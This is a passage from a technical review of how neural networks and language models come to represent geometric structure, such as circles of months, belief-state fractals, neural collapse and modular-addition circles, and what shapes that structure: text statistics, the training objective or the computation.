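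Real text departs from this ideal in two further ways. First, in Wikipedia, the exponential kernel doesn't fit C(0), the entry for a month paired with itself. Changing C(0) shifts every squared distance by the same amount, which again preserves the ranking but not the ratios. Second, about half the table's eigenvalues are negative, so the inner products match a version of the table with those signs reversed. That version has much the same symmetry but a different scale. Karkada and colleagues therefore predict the relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

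### Reading a coordinate from waves

A linear probe can recover a date from these waves because a weighted sum of sine waves of rising frequency can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that if a probe uses the first r components, its squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. At those rates, halving the error takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. The waves alone can therefore explain Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a probe on Llama-2 needs far more components to predict accurate values than to recover a rough order.

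The error fell as predicted when the probe estimated the years 1900 to 2020 from Wikipedia word vectors. But when there were as many components as training years, the probe fitted those years perfectly and its error on the other years peaked.

Exact solutions are harder to derive for maps because places are unevenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres and calculated the waves numerically. The strongest waves vary slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in word vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months, since the researchers both compared the patterns and chose the two parameters of the exponential decay by eye. They also left out the strongest pattern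 in Gemma, which marked states with two-token names, such as New York.

### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues took a table of 25,000 words and set the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together only as often as chance predicts. They then made 1,000-dimensional vectors from the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, so the circle does not only record how often months occur together. The inner products between the months' vectors also came close to the deleted entries.

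This happens because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while the opposite is true of "beach". If each seasonal word becomes more common around its own time of year, the co-occurrence of any two such words depends only on the gap between their seasons, and the table contains one large seasonal wave across many words. The eigenvalue of this wave grows with the number of seasonal words, whereas pairs of months account for only 144 entries, so deleting those entries hardly changes the strongest eigenvectors.

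Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The effect also depends on compression, because vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the table exactly would also reproduce the zeros.

This result narrows the difference between the copying view and the view that networks recover the structure of the world. No entry in the table records the time of year, but the time of year affects thousands of entries, and compressing the table recovers it. A network can therefore learn the world's structure from word counts, provided that this structure affects enough words.

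### When there is room for every word

Compression also matters in a simpler network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small number of dimensions and then reconstructs it. The input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. Because there are fewer dimensions than words, the directions that represent the words overlap, and the presence of one word interferes with the reading of another.

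Prieto and colleagues found that this interference can help when words tend to occur together, though researchers usually treat it as noise for the network to filter out. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, so when "December" appears in a passage, it adds to the evidence for "Christmas". The vectors for the months, whose correlations are cyclic, formed a circle.

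As the autoencoder got more dimensions, the months' vectors became almost perpendicular and the circle disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered shape for longer. Perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart, so their distances carry no information about the calendar. Extra dimensions don't have this effect in Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings, because those vectors have to reproduce the co-occurrence table. The autoencoder only has to encode which words are present, and correlations help with that mainly when there are few dimensions. The same text can therefore produce a circle or no calendar geometry, depending on the training objective and the number of dimensions.

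Prieto and colleagues also tested a case with no co-occurrence to copy. They trained a small network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an average R² of 0.98. The network needed something like coordinates to work out the directions, so the map came from the task.

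### Chords and stars

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the copying view from circles and lines to hierarchies of concepts. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend it to other symmetries. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging the items that leaves every entry in the co-occurrence table unchanged. For months, the rearrangements are shifts along the calendar. When such rearrangements can carry any item to any other, the mathematics of the symmetry fixes the form of the coordinates, and the text determines only a few remaining numbers, such as the size of each wave. (Formally, the coordinates are matrix entries of the symmetry group's irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks of its representations.)

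The musical example uses the 24 major and minor three-note chords. One symmetry shifts all chords by the same interval, and the other turns major chords into minor ones and reverses their order. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table that obeyed both symmetries exactly accounted for 82 percent of the variation in how chords occur together. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions in the strongest plane was 0.98.

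That plane contains the circle of fifths, in which C major is next to G major. C major and C sharp major are a semitone apart on the piano but 150 degrees apart on the circle. These distances follow how composers use the chords, so a researcher who chose pitch as the domain metric would wrongly conclude that they were badly distorted. The copying view predicts this kind of departure from pitch, and here the departure seems more useful than a faithful map of pitch would be.

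The other new example is the night sky. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that the sphere is the first of several sets of waves, with finer ones in later components, as with the circle of months. They found the finer waves in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, one of the five, the true angle between two objects in the sky accounted for about half the variation in their inner products.

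To find out whether text could be the source of Mistral's sphere, the researchers searched 24 astronomy books and kept four star guides in which co-occurrence tracked the angle between objects. Vectors made from the guides matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the labels were shuffled and 0.92 in Mistral. Part of the match results from the selection, because the researchers chose the guides for this relationship. A Wikipedia extract 130 times as large as the guides showed no such relationship. If Mistral's sphere comes from co-occurrence, it must therefore come from specialised writing, and simulations suggest this would take 32 to 64 times as much text as the four guides contain. Star catalogues that list coordinates are another possible source.

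### How far the account reaches into language models

The proofs by Karkada and colleagues and by Storan and colleagues concern word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) analyse a simplified version of a language model's last layer. They let the vectors for words and contexts take any values within a limit on their total size, and ask which values best predict the next word.

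Suppose that "A project starts on Monday and finishes on" continues with Tuesday half the time, Wednesday 30 percent of the time and Thursday 20 percent. If every other starting day gives the same percentages shifted along the week, the best vectors for the days have inner products that depend only on the gap between days. If a set of words is interchangeable, as colours might be in answers about people's favourites, the best output vectors are all equally far apart. Du and colleagues observed approximate versions of both patterns in Mistral 7B. But they proved only that the vectors for days separated by equal gaps are equally far apart, not that longer gaps give longer distances.

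Complete models also change a word's vector to suit its context. "May", for example, is a verb as well as a month, and its fixed word vector lies away from its place on the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion at every layer of Gemma 2 2B when the prompt was only the month's name. When they added "The month of the year is" before it, the distortion faded from layer to layer. A statistic pooled over all uses of "May" can't explain that correction. The same model also gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it receives years as separate digits, so this similarity comes from the input format rather than from when the years occur together.

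Context can also supply new statistics. Karkada and colleagues calculated the geometry that an exponential kernel would give to a square grid, and found that the centre was faithful but the edges were distorted. This resembles the grids that Park and colleagues observed in Llama. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model computes something like a co-occurrence table from the prompt.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They replaced attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from earlier ones, with a fixed table of how much each kind of token attends to each other kind on average. This table predicted the tokens' average vectors at successive layers, with a cosine above 0.9 through the middle layers of GPT-2. A table of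 co-occurrence counts predicted them less well. The attention table comes from the trained model and not from the text alone, so its success supports copying only indirectly, although the two tables are strongly correlated.

Averages matter less as training proceeds. Early on, Adler and colleagues could replace all the attention in three sizes of Pythia with its averages without making the predictions worse. The replacement began to worsen predictions around the time that the models learned to continue patterns from the prompt. The view that geometry copies the statistics of text therefore describes young models and the average vectors of mature models well, but it is a poor description of what a mature model does with a particular sentence.

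### Where copying and recovery part

When words co-occur steadily less as the true gap between the things they name grows, the view that geometry copies text statistics and the view that it recovers true distances predict the same circles, timelines and ranking of distances. Months are an example. In the Wikipedia extract that Storan and colleagues used, the average co-occurrence entry for each gap predicted the entries for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87, after they had separated "May" from the verb.

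The two views make different predictions where people write more about some parts of a domain than others. Wikipedia has many articles about the world wars, and the curve of years in word vectors trained on it has kinks at the years of both wars. Only the recovery view predicts that such kinks would fade in better networks. Distances between far-apart items also test the two views. Under an exponential kernel, the straight-line distance between two years hardly changes once they are far apart, whereas a network that stored dates along a straight line would keep distance proportional to the number of years between them.

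The uneven spacing of years in GPT-2 is a problem for the copying view as well as the recovery view. Karkada and colleagues report a symmetry for years in Wikipedia that implies roughly equal steps, so copying Wikipedia's statistics would not spread out the recent years. But GPT-2 learned from other web pages, so the relevant co-occurrences are better measured in OpenWebText, the public reconstruction of its training text that Adler and colleagues used. If co-occurrence in that text falls off faster between recent years, the uneven spacing could be a copy. If co-occurrence depends only on the number of years between two dates, the spacing must have come from somewhere else.

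## The view that the training objective decides which distances survive

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Inputs that require different outputs must have different activation vectors, or the loss stays high. But two inputs that always require the same output can share a vector without raising the loss, and every arrangement of vectors that produces the same outputs has the same loss. On this view, a network preserves a domain's distances only as far as the objective depends on them, so networks trained on the same data with different objectives should place the same inputs at different distances from each other.

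Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives a formula for the distances that matter to next-token prediction. The last stage of a language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Mabrok uses the Fisher information metric, in which the squared length of a small step in the activation vector is the variance of the resulting score changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A step that raises every score equally has length zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are plausible, a step that changes their scores by given amounts is five times as long when their probabilities are 50 and 50 percent as when they are 99 and 1 percent. Two vectors can therefore be far apart in a straight line and close by this metric. The metric covers only the next token, not the later tokens a language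 model must also predict.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out which distinctions a good predictor needs. They used hidden Markov processes. At each step, such a process moves among a few hidden states and emits a token, both with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can't always tell which state it is in, but can assign each state a probability. These probabilities make up the belief state.

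One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit". A reader who starts in the middle has these beliefs:

| Tokens seen | Belief (0, 1, random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
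| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, so a network that only had to predict that token could merge them. But if a 0 follows, the reader who saw "1, 0" should expect a 1, and the reader who saw "0, 1" should expect another 0. A network that had discarded the difference would then make worse predictions.

The rule for updating a belief η after token x is

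η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one given state to another, and **1** is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about this process consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the tokens seen so far. Updating beliefs after each token repeats the pattern of possible beliefs at ever smaller scales, forming a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the last layer's 64-number activation vectors to the three probabilities, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal. The fractal also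 appeared for inputs left out of the fitting, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that in Mess3 a linear map converts next-token probabilities into beliefs without loss, so a linear probe can't distinguish the two. The fractal therefore does not show that the network keeps more than its next-token predictions.

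Better evidence comes from a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but those between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues measured the distances after fitting the activations to the beliefs, so the result shows that beliefs can be read accurately from the activations, but not that straight-line distances in the whole activation space match those between beliefs.

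This geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers. The last layer represented it poorly, as the objective view predicts, since that layer only has to produce the next token.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a single state. It can't look back, so it must keep all these distinctions to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so the same proof doesn't apply directly. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. A transformer therefore doesn't need this geometry to reach the lowest possible loss, although training tends to produce it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same belief geometry in trained transformers and trained recurrent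 networks.

### From toy processes to language models

Balcells and colleagues tested six open language models on processes that probably weren't in their training data. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Once the models' predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted these beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities did. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief with the part for another, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief. The processes were unusually predictable and had distinctive belief shapes, so the results may not extend to other processes.

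Ordinary text has no known hidden process to compare a model's representations with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained language models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found one group supported by evidence from both prediction and intervention.

Real text also depends on many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten. The trained networks used about ten, and the directions for each process were perpendicular to those for the others. A given change of belief about one process therefore always adds the same amount to the squared distance, whereas in the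 242-dimensional arrangement the amount would also depend on the beliefs about the other four. Both arrangements allow perfect prediction, so the training objective doesn't determine which one the networks learn. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) also shows a limit of the objective view. When the processes were not quite independent, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues' networks still learned the ten-dimensional arrangement first, although it made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that separate beliefs can also be enough for two agents that respond to each other, provided that the beliefs start out uncorrelated.

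Belief states alone do not explain why Monday lies near Tuesday. Their coordinates are probabilities, which place all states of complete certainty equally far apart. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether hidden states that follow one another end up close together. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and averaged its activations for each of the eight states.

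In the first analysis, the averages formed a clear ring, but this could have been an artefact, because activations just after a switch might still reflect the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only the part of each document before the first switch, and the ring disappeared from the first two principal components. The best-fitting circle in the true order still explained 38 percent of the variance among the averages, more than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The figure would have been 29 percent if the averages had all been equally far apart, so the ring is real but faint. It was absent from a network trained on text whose states switched at random. The experiment doesn't distinguish the objective view from the view that geometry copies text statistics, because neighbouring states also produced neighbouring stretches of text.

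### A walker on a grid

The grid-walker study separates the information a network needs for its next prediction from what it needs for all later ones. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps up, down, left or right. In the first version, it must finish where it started. In the second, it must finish at one of two points, and in the third, it must return to the start while avoiding obstacles. Small transformers received up to eight moves and predicted the next one. Position and time are enough to predict the walker's whole future, but predicting only the next move often requires less information. In the first version, for example, a walker back at the start is equally likely to move in any direction, whether it has taken two steps or eight.

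All the transformers reached the lowest possible loss. Just after the first attention step, their activations were close to a linear function of x/t, y/t and log t, where x and y give the position and t is the number of moves so far. These three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variance in the averaged activations. This happens because each move has its own direction in activation space, with left opposite right and up opposite down, and attention averages the moves so far.

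This early representation is a map whose scale changes over time. It contains x/t instead of x, so the same gap between two positions is four times as wide after two steps as after eight. Distances can therefore match the grid within any one step without matching it across steps.

Later layers turned the map into probabilities for the next move. The early representations were almost interchangeable between the two versions without obstacles, with a CKA similarity score of at least 0.95. The score between a network trained with obstacles and one trained without them fell from 0.82 to 0.43 by the end of the layer. The obstacles also created three positions from which the walker could only go up or down, with equal probabilities. The early activations kept these positions apart because they led to different futures. Some networks trained on street routes keep position less cleanly and group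 corners by the moves that are legal there.

The researchers then trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These generally matched the transformers' loss, except for some of the smallest networks in the version with obstacles. Probes could also read position and time from the recurrent networks' states, but the three numbers accounted for only 48 to 79 percent of the variance in those states. The recurrent networks had no separate stage at which the map dominated. The objective determined which information both kinds of network needed, but the architecture affected how much of the distance between two states came from that information.

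### How classifiers erase distances

After long enough training, the distance between two images in a classifier's last layer can depend almost entirely on whether they have the same label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven standard image datasets, and continued training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer, the activation vectors for images of the same class moved closer to their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. They call this neural collapse.

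The usual loss for one picture is

log(1 + Σ exp(s_k − s_c)),

where s_c is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the scores s_k of all the others. This loss is above zero even when the answer is right, so training continues to push the correct score further above the rest. It also treats all wrong classes alike. Calling a cat a lorry costs no more than calling it a dog, so nothing in the labels favours placing cats nearer to dogs.

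Geometry limits how far apart the classes can all be. If C unit vectors have the same cosine between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine. This can't be negative, so the cosine can't be lower than −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, that limit is about −0.11, or an angle of about 96 degrees. Papyan and colleagues found that the class averages approached this limit. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) analyses a simplified network whose last-layer vectors can take any value, and proves that collapsed arrangements are among those with the lowest loss.

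If the classes were the days of the week, a fully collapsed classifier would put Monday as far from Thursday as from Tuesday, so even the ranking of distances would be lost. This applies to the last layer's representations of the training examples; earlier layers can keep more of the distances. The exact arrangement also needs at least C − 1 dimensions for C classes. A typical language model can't meet this requirement for its tokens because its vocabulary has many more tokens than its activation vectors have dimensions. Text also rarely has a single correct continuation, so training a language model on the probabilities of different continuations favors placing some words closer together than others.

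In ordinal regression, a network learns to place items in ranked categories. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that the average representation of each category then settles on a line, in order of rank. This preserves the order of the categories, but not necessarily equal spacing between them.

A network trained to predict a number can preserve the distances between target values. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) introduced a version of collapse for such targets, and Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found it in several layers before the output. Their networks predicted people's ages from photographs, steering and speed from a driving simulator, and the actions of simulated robots. In the collapsed layers, the activations varied along only about as many directions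 as there were numbers in the target, and their arrangement closely matched that of the targets. For a single number such as age, a perfect match would put the activations for all faces on a line, with distances proportional to differences in age. If the network instead learned ages as unrelated classes, collapse would put 30 as far from 31 as from 60.

The metric is then the one that the researcher chose for the labels. A network trained to predict the logarithm of age would tend to space faces by ratios of age, not by years. Rangamani and Unal found that collapse needed weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as well as a suitable loss. Collapse can also go too far. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that when the target has two dimensions, the activations can shrink onto something close to a curve, which has too few dimensions to reproduce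 the target.

### When an objective fixes the distances

An objective can also preserve every distance in a domain, at least in theory. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved this for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell related pairs of inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, from random pairs. Their theorem about distances assumes that:

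- each input comes from a hidden point on a sphere, and no two points give the same input;
- the hidden points are spread evenly over the sphere;
- the probability that two points form a related pair grows exponentially with the cosine of the angle between them;
- the network's vectors lie on a sphere of the same dimension;
- training reaches the lowest possible loss, with an unlimited supply of random pairs.

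Under these assumptions, the learned vectors are a rotation or reflection of the hidden points. As in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence, the best inner products match pointwise mutual information, up to scale and a constant. Here that quantity is a multiple of the hidden cosine plus a constant, so the learned angles match the hidden ones. The metric therefore comes from the third assumption, and if the data paired points by another rule, the inner products would follow that rule. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, networks still often recovered the hidden variables well when the data broke the assumptions.

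Next-token prediction fixes much less. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that score an output y for an input x by the inner product f(x) · g(y) and turn the scores into probabilities. The last step of most language models works this way. For any two outputs y and z,

log [p(y | x) / p(z | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(z)).

If two models give exactly the same probabilities, these products must all be the same in both. If the differences between output vectors also span the whole space in both models, f(x) in one model must be an invertible linear function of f(x) in the other.

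A linear function keeps coordinates readable but can change distances. Doubling the first number in every f(x) and halving the first number in every g(y) leaves all the probabilities the same, yet it can change which of two vectors is closer to a third. Equal predictions therefore guarantee a readable coordinate, the first of the five grades of claim, but not matching distances. Anything that does fix the distances must come from the architecture, penalties such as weight decay, or the course of training.

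*Nearly* equal predictions guarantee even less, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* For example, a classifier could have output vectors for ten classes of picture at equal intervals around a circle, and give every picture a long vector in the direction of its own class. Lengthening the picture vectors brings the probability of the right answer closer to 1, whatever the order of the classes around the circle. Two networks could therefore make almost identical predictions even if one put cats beside dogs and the other put them on opposite sides. In general, no linear map would turn one arrangement into the other. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in real image classifiers that predicted about equally well. The distances between representations may therefore differ between two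 language models with almost the same loss, even in their last layers.

### Geometry that memorising doesn't require

The objective view has more trouble explaining distances that the training task does not seem to need. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) with many separate paths of equal length running out from one central node. For each node, the network had to name a neighbour.

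The trained networks placed the last node of each path closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths, although those two nodes never appeared together in training. A network could also do the task with a lookup table, in which each node gets an arbitrary vector and later weights store which vectors go together. The distance between two vectors would then not depend on how many edges separate their nodes.

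This arrangement makes it easier for a network to name the first node of a path when given the last. A network using a lookup table would have to trace up to ten edges without writing down the steps. When each path's nodes are clustered together, the network only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose direction is most similar to the last node's. After training on 75 percent of the paths, networks named the first node of the remaining paths with up to 100 percent accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Training on this task can't explain the geometry, because the geometry also formed in networks trained only on edges.

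Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the other obvious explanations:

- *The network has no room for a lookup table.* When they fixed the node vectors at random values, networks with the same architecture could still memorise small graphs.
- *A lookup table is harder to learn.* On a small graph, one formed in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.
- *Geometry is more compact.* For graphs with about as many edges as nodes, such as this one, a lookup table needs at most twice as much information and sometimes no more.
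- *Penalties on the weights force the geometry.* It also appeared without them in wide networks.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the geometry to a simpler model, which has one vector per node and scores pairs by their inner products. When trained with the usual loss, this model keeps mainly the patterns that vary slowly across the graph, much like the spectral embeddings that appeared when Park and colleagues showed Llama a random walk. These patterns carry information about distant nodes because they change little from one neighbour to the next. For a ring of nodes, the model used only two dimensions even when it had 100 available. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial proof of why training keeps these patterns, and no proof of why deeper networks move from a lookup table to a geometry.

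*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model of factual memory in which each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and later weights select the attribute needed to answer a question. Those weights also worked on entirely new sets of facts without retraining. This may explain why storing facts in structured vectors is useful, but usefulness for later facts can't influence training on the current ones.

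Defenders of the objective view can still argue that the objective sets a minimum for what a network preserves, since the network must keep every distinction its predictions need. It is harder to argue that the objective determines all the other distances, because a lookup table and a geometric representation can reach the same loss. Which one the network learns depends on how the loss changes the weights step by step during training.

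Small details of the objective can still have large effects on distance. In some of Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, neighbouring nodes ended up far apart and nodes two edges apart ended up close, so a path zigzagged through activation space. The zigzags correct an error that slowly varying patterns cause. In those patterns, every node is most similar to itself, which leads the network to name the node it was given instead of a neighbour. When the researchers added examples in which each node counted as its own neighbour, naming the given node became a correct answer. The zigzags then usually disappeared and neighbours ended up close together, even though the added examples contained no new information about which nodes were connected.

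## The view that the computation sets the geometry

A network layer can easily do only a few things with the vectors it receives: take weighted sums, compare two vectors by their inner product, and cut off negative values. Whether a calculation is easy therefore depends on how the vectors are arranged. On this view, a representation takes the shape that suits the next calculation, and items that are close in the domain stay close in the representation only if that helps the calculation.

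Modular addition is the best-studied case. A network adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly. From its weights, the researchers worked out how it adds a and b:

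1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers go round the circle in one full count.
2. It calculates the coordinates of the sum from those of a and b. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.
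4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network needs several frequencies because, at any single one, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 percent improved it slightly.

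The network didn't use frequency 1, the only frequency that would put the numbers around a circle in counting order. If its five circles all had radius 1, consecutive numbers would be 3.73 apart, farther than the root-mean-square distance of 3.18 over all pairs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks start from the same circles but seem to combine the numbers differently. On an ordinary clock face, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The Clock, the method Nanda and colleagues described, adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The Pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30. Averaging is a weighted sum, so it is easier for a network than multiplying coordinates, as the Clock requires, but it fails for numbers on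 opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. More circles help because numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. A Pizza network was right 32.8 percent of the time when restricted to one circle and 91.4 percent of the time with three.

Later work has largely removed the distinction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares 703 trained networks and finds that the supposed Clock and Pizza types both first form the same disc of summed points, which is the Pizza arrangement. So did a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Later stages turn the disc into a ring ordered by the answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Nanda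 and colleagues were still right that the network turns addition into rotation, but probably wrong about how it combines the two numbers.

### Twelve numbers at frequency 5

With modulus 12 and frequency 5, number a lies at 150a degrees. On a circle of radius 1, 0 is 1.93 from 1 but only 0.52 from 5. The table gives the straight-line distances for every gap:

| Gap | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Frequencies 1 and 5 | All frequencies |
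|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 3.46 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 0.52 | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.46 |

The order around the circle at frequency 5 is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. This scrambling is useful because it places different wrong answers next to the right one. If the right answer is 1, the closest wrong answers are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and 8 and 6 at frequency 5, so only 1 scores near the top on both circles. With either circle alone, the best wrong answer gets 87 percent of the right answer's score, but with both it gets 50 percent. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all the known solutions narrow down the answer this way. They compare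 it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several smaller moduli.

In the last column, every pair is equally far apart. At frequency k, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(2πk × gap/12), and squared distances from different frequencies add up. For any gap except 0, the cosines for k = 0 to 11 sum to zero, so

Σ [1 − cos(2πk × gap/12)] = 12.

Frequencies 7 to 11 repeat frequencies 5 to 1, which accounts for the factor of 2 in the squared distance. Frequency 6 is not repeated and contributes a single coordinate, which alternates between even and odd numbers. With equal weight, this coordinate varies as much as each of the others. The distance is therefore √12, or 3.46, whatever the gap between the two numbers.

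A lookup table that gave every number its own perpendicular direction would produce the same pattern of distances, so the distances alone couldn't distinguish a network that adds by rotation from one that has memorised every sum. The circles are still there, but a researcher has to look for them in separate planes.

Every column preserves the structure of addition. On a given circle, adding 1 rotates every point by the same angle, so all pairs with the same gap are equally far apart. This structure, which mathematicians call a group, doesn't require 0 to be closer to 1 than to 5.

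The frequency-5 circle does preserve a different metric, the number of steps of *five* between two numbers. McCracken and colleagues give the step size for any frequency that shares no factor with the modulus. It is the number that, when multiplied by the frequency and divided by the modulus, leaves remainder 1. Here the step size is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 12. Distances along the circle are exactly proportional to this metric, so the circle passes the fourth grade. If the numbers stand for semitones, this is the circle of fifths, which Storan and colleagues found for chords. But a researcher who picks the step size after seeing the circle has not tested much, because each such circle fits its own metric perfectly, and there are 56 of them with modulus 113.

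### What decides the frequencies

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, offer a mathematical reason for the circles. They studied networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and looked for the weights of a given total size that give the right answer the largest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. In every set of weights that achieves the largest lead, each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron. Weights without this pattern can solve the task, but with a smaller lead. Training with a small penalty on large weights approached the predicted solution.

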